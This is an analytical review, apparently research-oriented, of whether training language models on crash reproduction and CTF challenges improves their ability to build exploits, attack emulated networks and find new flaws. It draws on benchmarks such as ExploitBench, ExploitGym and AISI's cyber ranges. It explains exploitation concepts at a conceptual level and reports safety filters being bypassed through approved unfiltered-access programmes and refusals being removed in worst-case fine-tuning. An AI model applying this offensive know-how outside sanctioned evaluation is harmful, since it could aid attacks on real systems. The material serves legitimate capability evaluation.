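The test, VLoc Bench, has 500 tasks from 290 real repositories. Vijay and colleagues report no overlap between it and the training set but don't say whether they separated the two by repository or only by vulnerability. The table shows the effect of GRPO on models they had already fine-tuned on security texts and recordings of code searches. Precision is the share of named files that are flawed, recall is the share of flawed files the model names, and F1 combines the two.

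| Parameters | F1 | Precision | Recall | Files named per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.108 → 0.135 | 0.149 → 0.136 | 0.101 → 0.178 | 1.30 → 4.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.188 → 0.209 | 0.263 → 0.262 | 0.179 → 0.224 | 1.55 → 2.95 |
| 3 billion | 0.198 → 0.223 | 0.240 → 0.303 | 0.228 → 0.221 | 2.68 → 1.84 |

All three models improved. The smallest named three times as many files as before training and was right about a slightly smaller share of them. Much of its gain may come from naming more files, as may also be true of depthfirst's model. The largest named fewer files and was right about a larger share of them, which is better evidence that it learned to tell flawed code from harmless code. Its final score is close to GPT-5.5's, which was 0.221 or 0.229 depending on its reasoning setting.

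Performance depends heavily on the size of the repository. The largest Antares model reached an F1 of 0.83 on the 20 tasks with less than 100 kilobytes of code, but fell below 0.04 on the most complex quarter of all tasks. A small repository can be searched almost completely in 15 commands, while in a large one the same suspicious pattern appears in many harmless places. Allowing more commands doesn't solve this. GPT-5.5 improved slightly when its limit rose from 15 to 30, but did much worse with 100. A skill that carries over to unfamiliar small projects may therefore still be of little use in a large one.

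Vijay and colleagues also tested their models on ordinary software faults by having them find the files that a bug report concerns. The largest model performed nearly as well as a 4-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained specifically for this task. But the fine-tuning data had included general code searches, so the result can't be attributed to the vulnerability training alone.

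### Unfamiliar agent harnesses

The agent harness can also be new to a model, and changing it can alter the model's score even if its skill stays the same. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) tests five changes to small models' prompts and supporting software, without any training, and concludes that the remaining bottleneck is finding the weakness.

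Prompt wording alone can have a large effect on a model's score. When Normann and colleagues replaced their detailed instructions with a minimal version, the untrained Qwen3-4B fell from 42.1% to 21.7%. PrivEsc-LLM, which was trained with only one prompt, scored between 88.3% and 91.7% with all three they tried. The training evidently made the model less dependent on its instructions. But the tools stayed the same, so this is a mild change of harness.

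Xiaomi's team tested a larger change by training a model in four simple harnesses of their own and testing it in three it had not trained in: Codex, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. Its average score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from about 50% to 66% in these three harnesses. The team repeated the experiment with their 9-billion-parameter model on three other coding benchmarks, and *MiMo-V2.6* gives the score in every harness. Averaging these scores gives a transfer ratio for each benchmark.

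| Benchmark | Four training harnesses | Three new harnesses | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.6 → 66.7 (+4.1) | 61.8 → 64.4 (+2.5) | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 45.6 → 47.8 (+2.2) | 42.7 → 44.7 (+2.0) | 0.93 |
| MiMo Code Bench (mini) | 54.4 → 61.8 (+7.4) | 51.3 → 55.2 (+3.9) | 0.53 |

Between half and nearly all of the gain carried over to the new harnesses. These ratios are easier to interpret than most because starting scores are similar in the two groups of harnesses. The ratio for SWE-bench Pro is the least certain because both gains are small. The experiment shows that the skill transfers across harnesses, but not that training in several harnesses is the reason, because it has no comparison with a model trained in a single harness and tested on the new ones.

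All of these tests measure coding. Xiaomi's team also varied the harness for security tasks, but published no security scores from a harness that the model had not trained with. Coding results may not predict security results well, because security harnesses can differ in what they let a model observe as well as in how it issues commands. In Xiaomi's crash tasks, the model has the compiled program and can run it under a debugger, while the original CyberGym provides only source code and a way to submit inputs. A model that has learned to rely on inspecting the program's memory could perform much worse when it has to work from the source code alone.

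## From reproducing a crash to building an exploit

Reproducing a crash is only the start of an attack, even if a model can do it in unfamiliar code with whatever tools it is given. Crash training doesn't require the later steps, so building exploits is a good test of whether the training carries over to other offensive skills.

### Why a crash is not yet an attack

To exploit a memory error, an attacker needs some control over which memory the program overwrites and what it writes there. In the earlier example of the overlong name, the attack works only if the name runs far enough to reach the account number and the right characters land exactly on it. Many flaws offer less control. For example, a program that reads one byte too far may crash every time without giving an attacker anything useful.

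Modern systems also have protections that turn many attempted attacks into crashes. Address randomisation puts a program's code and data in different places on each run, so the attacker doesn't know which addresses to target. A stack canary is a secret value stored next to sensitive data, and the program stops if the value has changed. A sandbox confines the code that handles untrusted input, so taking over that code doesn't give the attacker control of the rest of the system.

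Getting past these protections usually takes several steps. The attacker first turns the flaw into a primitive, a small but dependable ability such as reading a chosen piece of memory. The attacker then uses that primitive to help build stronger ones, until the program runs the attacker's own instructions. A mistake at any step tends to crash the program and end the attempt.

Some exploitable flaws don't crash the program at first. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues) describes one in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The input that demonstrated the flaw caused only a harmless error message in the ordinary version of V8. GPT-5.4 still turned the flaw into code execution with the usual protections off, but failed when the researchers turned them back on.

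A sanitizer halts the program at the first memory error, so training with sanitizers never exposes the model to what the program would have done next, which is where exploitation begins. For this reason, Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the ordinary programs in their benchmark without sanitizers. Crash training can teach a model to write inputs that reach a chosen place in the code and to use a debugger, both of which an exploit requires. It gives little practice in controlling memory, defeating protections or chaining primitives.

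### Three harder benchmarks

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still requires only a crash, but in much more complex software. Its 344 flaws come from V8, SpiderMonkey (the JavaScript engine in Firefox) and the Linux kernel. Each task gives the model the type of flaw, the expected error and the part of the source code to examine, but not the flaw's exact location. The model has to write a program that drives the engine or kernel into the right state, which is harder than feeding bytes to a fuzz harness. If training improved results here, that would show that it transfers to new software, but not that it transfers to exploitation. GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the tasks. GLM-5, the best of the three open-weight models, solved 13 tasks, or 4%.

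The benchmark also provides some evidence that a language model can judge crashes reliably. The judge receives the results of running each input on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions of the software. It accepted 97% of the genuine successes, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were genuine. CyberGym's two-version check would have rejected 204 of the 464 genuine successes.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit. It gives the model a known V8 flaw and its patch, leaves the normal protections on, and checks for 16 milestones in five tiers. The checks are automatic and use random values that change each round, so a model can't pass by copying an address from an earlier run. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in at least one of three attempts.

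| Tier | Milestones | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the flawed code | 2 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 3 | 16 | 23 | 27 | 37 |
| Build primitives inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 0 | 16 | 13 | 35 |
| Build primitives that work outside it | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Take control of the program | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 |

Kimi K2.6 triggered about two-thirds as many flaws as Gemini 3.1 Pro but built no primitives, while Gemini built them for 16 flaws. So a model's skill at triggering flaws is a poor guide to its skill at exploiting them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the escape from the sandbox as a "capability cliff" that only Mythos Preview crossed reliably. More turns might not have helped the other models much, since their failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn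 limit.

Epoch AI, a research group, explains that an ExploitBench score is the average share of milestones reached, not the share of flaws exploited. Five of the 16 milestones require only reaching or triggering the flaw, so a model that passed those five on every flaw and never built a primitive would score 5/16, or 31%.

ExploitGym counts complete exploits. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 V8 and 193 the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw, so it doesn't have to reproduce the crash from scratch. To succeed, it must run unauthorized code and use that code to read a secret flag. A separate agent then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

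In the original tests, with two hours per task and the main protections off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the protections on, those numbers fell to 45 and 21, and four of the seven models succeeded on none. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

### MiMo-V2.6's results

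Xiaomi's security training rewarded only reproducing crashes. The team chose this task partly because they see it as a foundation for exploit development, privilege escalation and capture-the-flag exercises, in effect predicting that the skill will transfer. *MiMo-V2.6* gives these scores, in per cent, for the previous model, the two new ones and three closed models.

| Benchmark | V2.5-Pro | V2.6-Flash | V2.6-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
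|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproduction) | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – | – | – |
| MiMo Cyber Bench (in-house) | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 | – | – | – |
| SEC-bench Pro (harder reproduction) | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | – | 79.1 | – |
| ExploitBench (progress towards an exploit) | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym (complete exploits) | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 22.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |

The gain from V2.5-Pro to V2.6-Pro shrinks as the task becomes less like the one in training. It is 54.0 points on CyberGym, 48.6 on SEC-bench Pro, 31.3 on ExploitBench and 17.6 on ExploitGym. With V2.5-Pro as the baseline, the transfer ratios relative to CyberGym are 0.90 for SEC-bench Pro, 0.58 for ExploitBench and 0.33 for ExploitGym.

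The last ratio understates the change, because the older model could exploit almost nothing. Its 0.2% on ExploitGym is about two tasks, while the newer model's 17.8% is about 160, slightly more than Mythos Preview's total in May, although Mythos Preview may have been tested with different settings. The odds of success rose roughly a hundredfold on ExploitGym, compared with about 23-fold on CyberGym. The ExploitGym figure is very rough because the older model had only about two successes, but there is no sign here that exploitation improved less than crash reproduction.

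The gain on ExploitBench also goes beyond better triggering. V2.6-Pro's score of 47.9% corresponds to an average of 7.7 milestones per flaw. At most five of these can come from reaching and triggering the flaw, so at least 2.7 on average must involve building or using primitives. Flash's score corresponds to an average of 4.0 milestones, which it could in principle have reached without building any primitives.

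The in-house test is harder to interpret. V2.5-Pro scored zero on it, despite solving 40% of CyberGym, while Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model, scored 5.7% on a reduced version. Perhaps the team selected tasks that the older model had failed, or perhaps V2.5-Pro had trouble with the format. Either would exaggerate the rise from 0.0 to 80.2.

### Two models with the same crash skill

Flash and Pro went through similar training and score about the same at reproducing crashes on CyberGym, yet Pro builds three times as many exploits. This may be because CyberGym has become too easy to separate them. Epoch AI argues the same about GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, whose similar scores on nearly solved benchmarks hid a large difference in exploit skill.

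The SEC-bench Pro results give this explanation some support. Pro scores 19 points higher than Flash on that benchmark, so it is better at reproducing difficult flaws. But on the in-house test they are only three points apart, even though both score about 20 points below the maximum. The two models seem to have learned the trained task about equally well and to differ on harder or less familiar work.

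The gap between Pro and Flash is also somewhat wider for exploitation than for hard reproduction. Pro's odds of success are 3.4 times Flash's on ExploitGym and 2.2 times on SEC-bench Pro. If each score comes from one run of the full benchmark, the difference between these multiples is about two standard errors, so it might be due to chance.

Pro has about three times as many parameters as Flash (1.02 trillion against 310 billion), though Flash was pretrained on more data (48 trillion tokens against 30 trillion). Pro may have learned more about how memory behaves, or may make fewer mistakes in a long chain of steps. Such an advantage doesn't show up on ordinary coding benchmarks, since Flash scores 67.9% on DeepSWE and Pro 71.9%, and the two are half a point apart on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form. Whatever the cause, a model can become very good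 at reproducing crashes and remain weak at exploiting them.

V2.6-Pro also compares better with closed models at coding than at exploitation. On DeepSWE, it falls between Claude Fable 5, at 70.0%, and Claude Opus 5, at 74.0%, but on ExploitBench it trails them by 30 and 22 points, respectively. We would expect this if training on reproduction alone leaves later steps undeveloped and the other developers trained on those steps too. But the closed models may also be larger or better in other ways, and the table has no CyberGym scores for them. GPT-5.6 Sol's 13-point lead on SEC-bench Pro suggests that V2.6-Pro is already behind at difficult reproduction.

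Safety filters could make the closed models look weaker than they are. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's default filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5, so they ran their main tests through programmes that give approved researchers unfiltered access. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3% in Xiaomi's test, so filters didn't stop it entirely, but if they stopped some attempts, its real lead is larger.

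### Whether the security tasks caused the gains

V2.6-Pro differs from the older V2.5-Pro in much more than its practice at reproducing crashes, so we can't conclude from comparing them that this practice taught it to build exploits.

Before reinforcement learning, V2.6-Pro went through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training. The mid-training data included whole code repositories and recordings of agents doing coding, office, visual and research tasks, with documents of up to a million tokens. In reinforcement learning, 68% of tasks were coding and only 4% were security. The team then used distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of specialised teacher models, to add skills that are hard to reward automatically. The scores in the table were measured after all these stages.

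Scores on tasks unrelated to security rose just as sharply between V2.5-Pro and V2.6-Pro. AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, went from 16.0% to 53.1%. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex command-line jobs, went from 1.5% to 34.9%, about twice the rise on ExploitGym from a similarly low start. A model that improves this much at long technical tasks would probably get better at exploitation even without security training.

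The timing of the coding gains also weakens the case for reinforcement learning as the main cause. On DeepSWE, V2.5-Pro scored 19.0%. V2.6-Pro scored 58.4% at the start of reinforcement learning and reached 72.6% during that stage, so about three-quarters of the total gain came from earlier stages. Distillation seems to have made little difference, since the final score was 71.9%. If exploitation followed the same course, most of its improvement also came before reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't report exploit scores from the start of reinforcement learning, which are needed to check this.

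The run included roughly 1,900 security tasks. With 16 attempts at each, that comes to about 30,000 attempts, nearly four times as many as in the whole Random-Crypto experiment, which weakens the objection that security tasks were only a small share of the run. About 1,000 such tasks were enough to make Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model much better at reproduction. So a few thousand tasks can teach reproduction, but we don't know whether they also teach exploitation.

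The corrected CyberGym resembles the training tasks, so the gain on reproduction may be inflated and the transfer ratios too low. The corrections don't affect ExploitBench or ExploitGym. But ExploitGym's 520 ordinary programs come largely from OSS-Fuzz, the source of Xiaomi's training tasks, so V2.6-Pro may have trained on some of the same flaws. ExploitGym supplies the triggering input, so remembering that input would help little, but familiarity with the code might help more. Separate scores for V8 and the kernel would avoid most of this overlap.

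### The comparison that would settle it

To isolate the effect of the security tasks, Xiaomi could take V2.6-Pro as it was just before reinforcement learning and train two copies for the same number of steps and tokens. One would train on the original mix of tasks, and the other on the same mix with coding tasks replacing the 4% that are security tasks. Xiaomi would then test both copies before distillation, with the same tools and time limits, and compare them with the starting model. The difference between the copies would be the effect of the security tasks, and the second copy's improvement over the starting model would show how much everything else in the mix contributed.

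ExploitGym is large enough for this comparison. If both copies scored near 18%, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the test would probably detect an effect of four or five points, about a quarter of the rise from V2.5-Pro. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much two runs differ by chance, but it would be expensive at this scale.

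Xiaomi's team has run something close to each half of the experiment but has not reported how well either model builds exploits. They trained the 9-billion-parameter model on security tasks alone and measured its security skill only by crash reproduction. They also trained Flash on coding tasks alone and published only its DeepSWE scores. Running both models on ExploitBench before and after training would be an easy first step. ExploitGym would be less suitable for the smaller model, which might fail nearly every task and show no change even if it had learned something.

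No published study from 2026 appears to have made the full comparison. In *Feyospace-v1*, Li, W and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models on successful attempts at known vulnerabilities, but the training data also included coding tasks, capture-the-flag exercises and full exploits. All three models improved on CyberGym, but because the training data was mixed, the results can't show how much training on reproduction alone would help a model build an exploit.

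## From capturing flags to attacking networks

A working exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program on one machine, and whatever is worth stealing is often elsewhere. CTF training goes further than crash training because it rewards a model only for completing an attack. But each target is small and self-contained, so the training may not help a model break into a whole network.

### What a flag leaves out

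Suppose a thief wants the lending library's membership records. The website doesn't hold them, but a settings file on its server contains a password. The password also opens a shared staff folder, where an old script names the database server and an account that can read the database. Each step is easy on its own, but it's hard to find out which machines exist, decide which to try, and remember a password long enough to notice that it works elsewhere.

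The organisers of a CTF exercise do most of this in advance by choosing the target, labelling the challenge as cryptography or web, and guaranteeing that it has a solution. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that evaluates advanced models, therefore tests them on both CTFs and emulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, notes that even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines and can take human experts weeks.

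CTF players also don't need to avoid detection. Trying thousands of wrong passwords would set off alarms at a well-run company, but in a CTF it only takes time. Under GRPO, a quiet attempt and a noisy one earn the same reward if both capture the flag. Training therefore doesn't encourage stealth, and it will favour noisy methods wherever they succeed more often.

Scoring only by captured flags also hides partial progress. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) instead gave credit for checkpoints such as recovering a password or gaining a first foothold. On ten challenges that each required attacking a complete virtual machine, the best of ten moderately priced models passed 35% of the checkpoints on average. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag on any of these challenges, so counting flags would have given every model a score of zero.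 The agents did worst on challenges that required an unusual discovery or a long series of adjustments, which make up most of the work of attacking a network.

### CTF-Dojo

The CTF-Dojo experiment is a good test of how much a model can learn from flags alone. Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on their 486 successful recordings, then gave each model one attempt at each of 323 challenges from three existing benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of challenges each model solved before and after training.

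| Model | High school (InterCode-CTF, 91 challenges) | University (NYU CTF Bench, 192) | Professional (Cybench, 40) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 46.5 → 53.8 | 0.8 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 10.0 | 14.2 → 18.9 |
| 14B | 55.0 → 71.4 | 2.6 → 5.7 | 12.5 → 17.5 | 18.6 → 25.7 |
| 32B | 60.0 → 83.5 | 4.7 → 10.4 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 20.3 → 31.9 |

The 32B model gained 11.6 points overall. Elsewhere in the paper its starting score is 22.0%, which would make the gain 9.9 points. Either gain is about three standard errors, so the improvement is almost certainly real.

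More than half of the extra challenges the trained model solved (about 21 of 37) were at high-school level. At professional level it solved seven challenges, up from two, a gain of only 1.8 standard errors. But the training doesn't seem to help less on harder challenges. It multiplied the odds of success by 3.4 at high-school level, 2.4 at university level and 4.0 at professional level.

The recordings are a lopsided sample of what attackers do. The training set includes only challenges that at least one of the two teacher models could solve, and the teachers were much better at some categories than others.

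| Category | Challenges available | Solved by a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 228 | 141 (62%) |
| Exploitation of compiled programs | 163 | 20 (12%) |
| Reverse engineering | 123 | 52 (42%) |
| Miscellaneous | 85 | 36 (42%) |
| Forensics | 38 | 17 (45%) |
| Web | 21 | 8 (38%) |

Breaking into a machine mostly requires skill in web attacks and in exploiting compiled programs. These two categories made up 28 of the 274 training challenges (10%), while cryptography made up half. This is a general weakness of execution-filtered fine-tuning, because the filter keeps what the teachers can already do, and students get the least practice in the skills their teachers lack.

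The recordings are also short. Most successful attempts took 5 to 15 turns out of a maximum of 40, and the team dropped any recording longer than 32,768 tokens. A student therefore saw few examples of an agent keeping track of a long operation.

Two comparisons suggest that the students mainly learned how to work through a CTF challenge. The 32B student scored 31.9% overall, close to the 30.3% of its better teacher, DeepSeek-V3. Cyber-Zero, which runs no programs, brought the same base model to 33.4%, so a model can evidently learn most of what these benchmarks measure without interacting with a real system. But Cyber-Zero used 9,464 recordings, about 19 times as many as the 32B student, so checking recordings by execution seems to greatly reduce the number needed.

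All three tests were also CTFs, and some were closely related to the training challenges. Zhuo and colleagues removed three challenges that appeared in both sets, but the NYU benchmark comes from the CSAW competitions of 2017 to 2023, and the training archive includes other CSAW challenges from some of the same years. CTF-Dojo is good evidence that training on CTF challenges helps a model solve new ones, but it didn't test attacks on networks.

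### OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss

OpenAI tested this in August 2025. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the company wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model with further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with good infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget, then did the training themselves with OpenAI's reinforcement-learning methods.

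The training set contained 264 public CTF challenges at high-school, university and unclassified levels. They covered cryptography, reverse engineering, web attacks, forensics and exploiting compiled programs. The model worked in a terminal with security tools installed, and it could browse the web. To stop it from looking up answers, the team blocked every solution site they could find and any page containing the flag. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training and set aside professional-level challenges for the final test.

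They also tested the model on five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks. The team rated four easy and one medium. In one of the easy ranges, the agent had to exploit a badly written web server, find login details for the cloud service behind it, and use them to change a network rule that blocked access to the target. The medium range was an online shop where the agent had to move between several machines using an unprotected server, an SQL injection and leaked passwords. Wallace and colleagues had no human results for comparison but expected a security professional to solve all five.

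The trained model did slightly better than the original on professional CTFs, but the difference was within the error bars. It still scored below o3, then one of OpenAI's best models. On the ranges, every model scored 0% unless the team gave it hints.

The team tried other ways to get more out of the model. They fine-tuned it on successful recordings from a precursor of o3, which is the CTF-Dojo method, and they had it propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these added more than four percentage points. They also estimated how far repetition alone could take it, using a version of the pass@k formula that allows for attempts failing in similar ways:

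pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of one attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are. They are fully independent when α = 1, while at α = 0.5 a hundred attempts are worth only ten independent ones. According to the fitted curve, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of open-source code, but Wallace and colleagues point out that needing so many would probably deter someone who wants to stay hidden on a live system.

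They attributed most failures to problems that had little to do with security. The model misunderstood the time limits on its tools, wasted hours on slow commands, misread output, dropped promising approaches and guessed at answers. On the ranges, it often used the hints poorly. Removing refusals and adding a browser had helped a sister model trained on biology, but neither helped here. The original model never refused these tasks, and 74% of the time the trained model didn't try to browse.

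Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training set was small and strong in cryptography but contained no zero-days (flaws in real software that its developers don't yet know about). Their agent harness was simple, and other researchers had got better results from harnesses that split an attack among several agents.

### Newer models on cyber ranges

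The zeros of 2025 no longer reflect what models can do. AISI's main range, The Last Ones, emulates a company network with about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, added results for GPT-5.5 and a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a much harder range.

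| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
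| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, which emulates an industrial site, were in some ways easier to attack than a real company's network. Nobody defended them, and a model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI's designers had also planted the weaknesses, so a route to the end was guaranteed to exist, as in a CTF.

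Zero Energy removes some of these advantages. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as a fictional research company with separate Windows networks for corporate, management and research work. Security software runs on the machines, and administrators log in from a dedicated workstation. AISI planted no route through the networks. The agent starts with a network connection but no account, and it has to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password. The models received only that objective, so they had to choose their own intermediate targets. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

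This is strong evidence that current models can manage long chains of steps and choose their own targets within a network. It is much weaker evidence that they can stay unnoticed, because no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well on the emulated machines. A mistake in the router's settings let the models skip the intended first stage of the attack, breaking into an outward-facing machine, and reach internal services directly. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.

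AISI tests finished models, whose training differs in countless ways, so these results can't show what practice on flags contributed. They do allow a comparison between skill at short tasks and skill on ranges. AISI's short tasks resemble CTFs and cover much the same subjects. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, that did relatively worse on ranges:

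| Open-weight model | Closed model it matches on short tasks | How far it gets on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, an older model |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model |

Two models can therefore be about equally good at CTF-like tasks and still differ in how far they get through a network, much as MiMo-V2.6's two versions reproduce crashes equally well but differ at exploiting them. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks because it has only a few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long operation.

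*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, separates the two kinds of task in a similar way. It reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 well-defined challenges at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on complete attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Succeeding at least once is an easier standard than an average over attempts, so the real gap between the two kinds of task may be smaller than it appears.

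### Why CTF training did so little for gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues blame the base model more than the training. gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on agentic tasks, so it probably already had the habits that are easiest to learn from CTF practice, such as using a terminal sensibly. The remaining failures were ones that the earlier training had not fixed either.

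CTF-Dojo gives this explanation some support. It used 274 training challenges, slightly more than OpenAI's 264, in much the same categories. Fine-tuning on successful recordings clearly improved Qwen3 but barely changed gpt-oss. If the method or the amount of data were the whole problem, Qwen3 should have barely improved too. Qwen3 started out less capable and probably had more basic habits to learn.

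However, the two results may conflict less than they seem to. Most of Qwen3's extra successes were on high-school challenges, where gpt-oss was already strong, and at the professional level neither study found a gain clearly larger than chance. OpenAI's measure could also have missed an improvement because it counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. A model that solves a challenge on 20% of attempts already has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 12, so doubling its success rate to 40% would add less than seven points.

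The choice of data probably also contributed. If OpenAI's algorithm compares attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, then challenges that gpt-oss always solved gave it no training signal, and the useful part of the training set was much smaller than the full 264 challenges. gpt-oss also doesn't seem to have reached the limit of what it could learn from security training, since depthfirst reports improving the same base model with practice on smart-contract audits. More relevant exercises might have helped with the ranges. One of OpenAI's easy ranges centres on privilege escalation, and PrivEsc-LLM shows that even a 4-billion-parameter model can become very good at that stage with direct practice.

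The zero on the ranges is weak evidence about whether CTF skill transfers. The training had produced no clear gain on CTFs, so there was little to transfer. And o3, which was better at CTFs, also scored zero, so the ranges were too hard to show a difference in skill even where one existed. Suppose a range has ten steps and a model has a 50% chance of completing each one, stopping at its first failure. It would finish 0.1% of runs. If training raised its chance to 70% per step, it would still finish only 2.8%, and a handful of runs would probably show zero both times. But the average number of steps completed would rise from 1.0 to 2.3, so counting steps could detect the improvement.

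Repeating the experiment would be more informative now. GLM-5.2 keeps pace with Claude Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of The Last Ones before it stalls, so it has room to improve or get worse. Researchers could train it on CTFs, check that it got better at new ones, and count its steps on the range before and after. If they counted only complete solutions, they would need more than AISI's usual ten runs. Even the rise from three solutions in ten to six between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints is only about 1.4 standard errors.

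## Real software with unknown flaws

Every crash task and CTF exercise starts from a flaw that somebody has already found. When a model searches current software for new flaws, nobody can tell it what the bug is, where to look or whether there is one. A large program may also contain dozens of bugs, many of them trivial. Finding one does little for users until the program's maintainers accept the report.

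### Searching without a description

In *CyberGym*'s tests, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, reproduced 9.4% of the flaws when given a description and 3.5% without one, which gives a rough idea of how much a description helps. Newer models do far better, but they often find a different flaw from the one on record. In *CyberGym-E2E*, which gives an agent only the code, GPT-5.4 produced a crash on 67.9% of 920 tasks and a working repair on 65.9%. Its repair stopped the recorded crash on only 22.2% of tasks, usually because it had found a different bug. Discovery is easier than reproduction in this respect, because any bug counts.

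Hunting for bugs is harder in other respects, because the model has to decide when to stop, whereas a reproduction task ends at the right crash. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) asked models to find as many distinct crashes as possible in 77 tasks, each containing at least one confirmed bug. Claude Opus 4.8 crashed the program in 60 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50, but Sonnet scored higher on the easier tasks. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to Opus stopping early. About half of its runs ended by turn 51 of a possible 100, although the prompt asked for a thorough search.

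A high score at reproducing known flaws also does not guarantee success at finding unknown ones. In Ding and Wu's tests, GLM-5.3 triggered the intended flaw in 78.8% of CyberGym tasks. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 and six other models the compiled code of 12 Windows components, without source code or hints. GLM-5.3 found 13 distinct flaws and GPT-6 Sol found 116.

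GLM-5.3 usually looked in the right places, opening 113 of the 154 functions in which at least one model found a flaw. It ran nearly as many experiments as GPT-6 Sol (about 12,600 against 13,300), but caused only 76 crashes to GPT-6 Sol's 431. The lack of source code may explain why GLM-5.3 did so much worse here than on CyberGym, but not why it did worse than GPT-6 Sol, which had no source code either. Here the model had to work out for itself which suspicious code was worth pursuing, whereas in CyberGym it could learn this from the description.

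### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a model reads functions one at a time and flags those it thinks are flawed. It catches 90% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it would be right 92.5% of the time. The share of its alarms that are true depends on how common flaws are:

share of true alarms = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of functions with a flaw, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The table applies the formula to a program with 10,000 functions. All the numbers are invented.

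| Flawed functions per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (balanced benchmark) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 30 | 270 | 485 | 36% |
| 3 | 27 | 499 | 5% |

The model is equally good in every row. In the last row, a maintainer would have to read nearly 20 reports to find each real flaw. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.27% for even half the reports to be correct.

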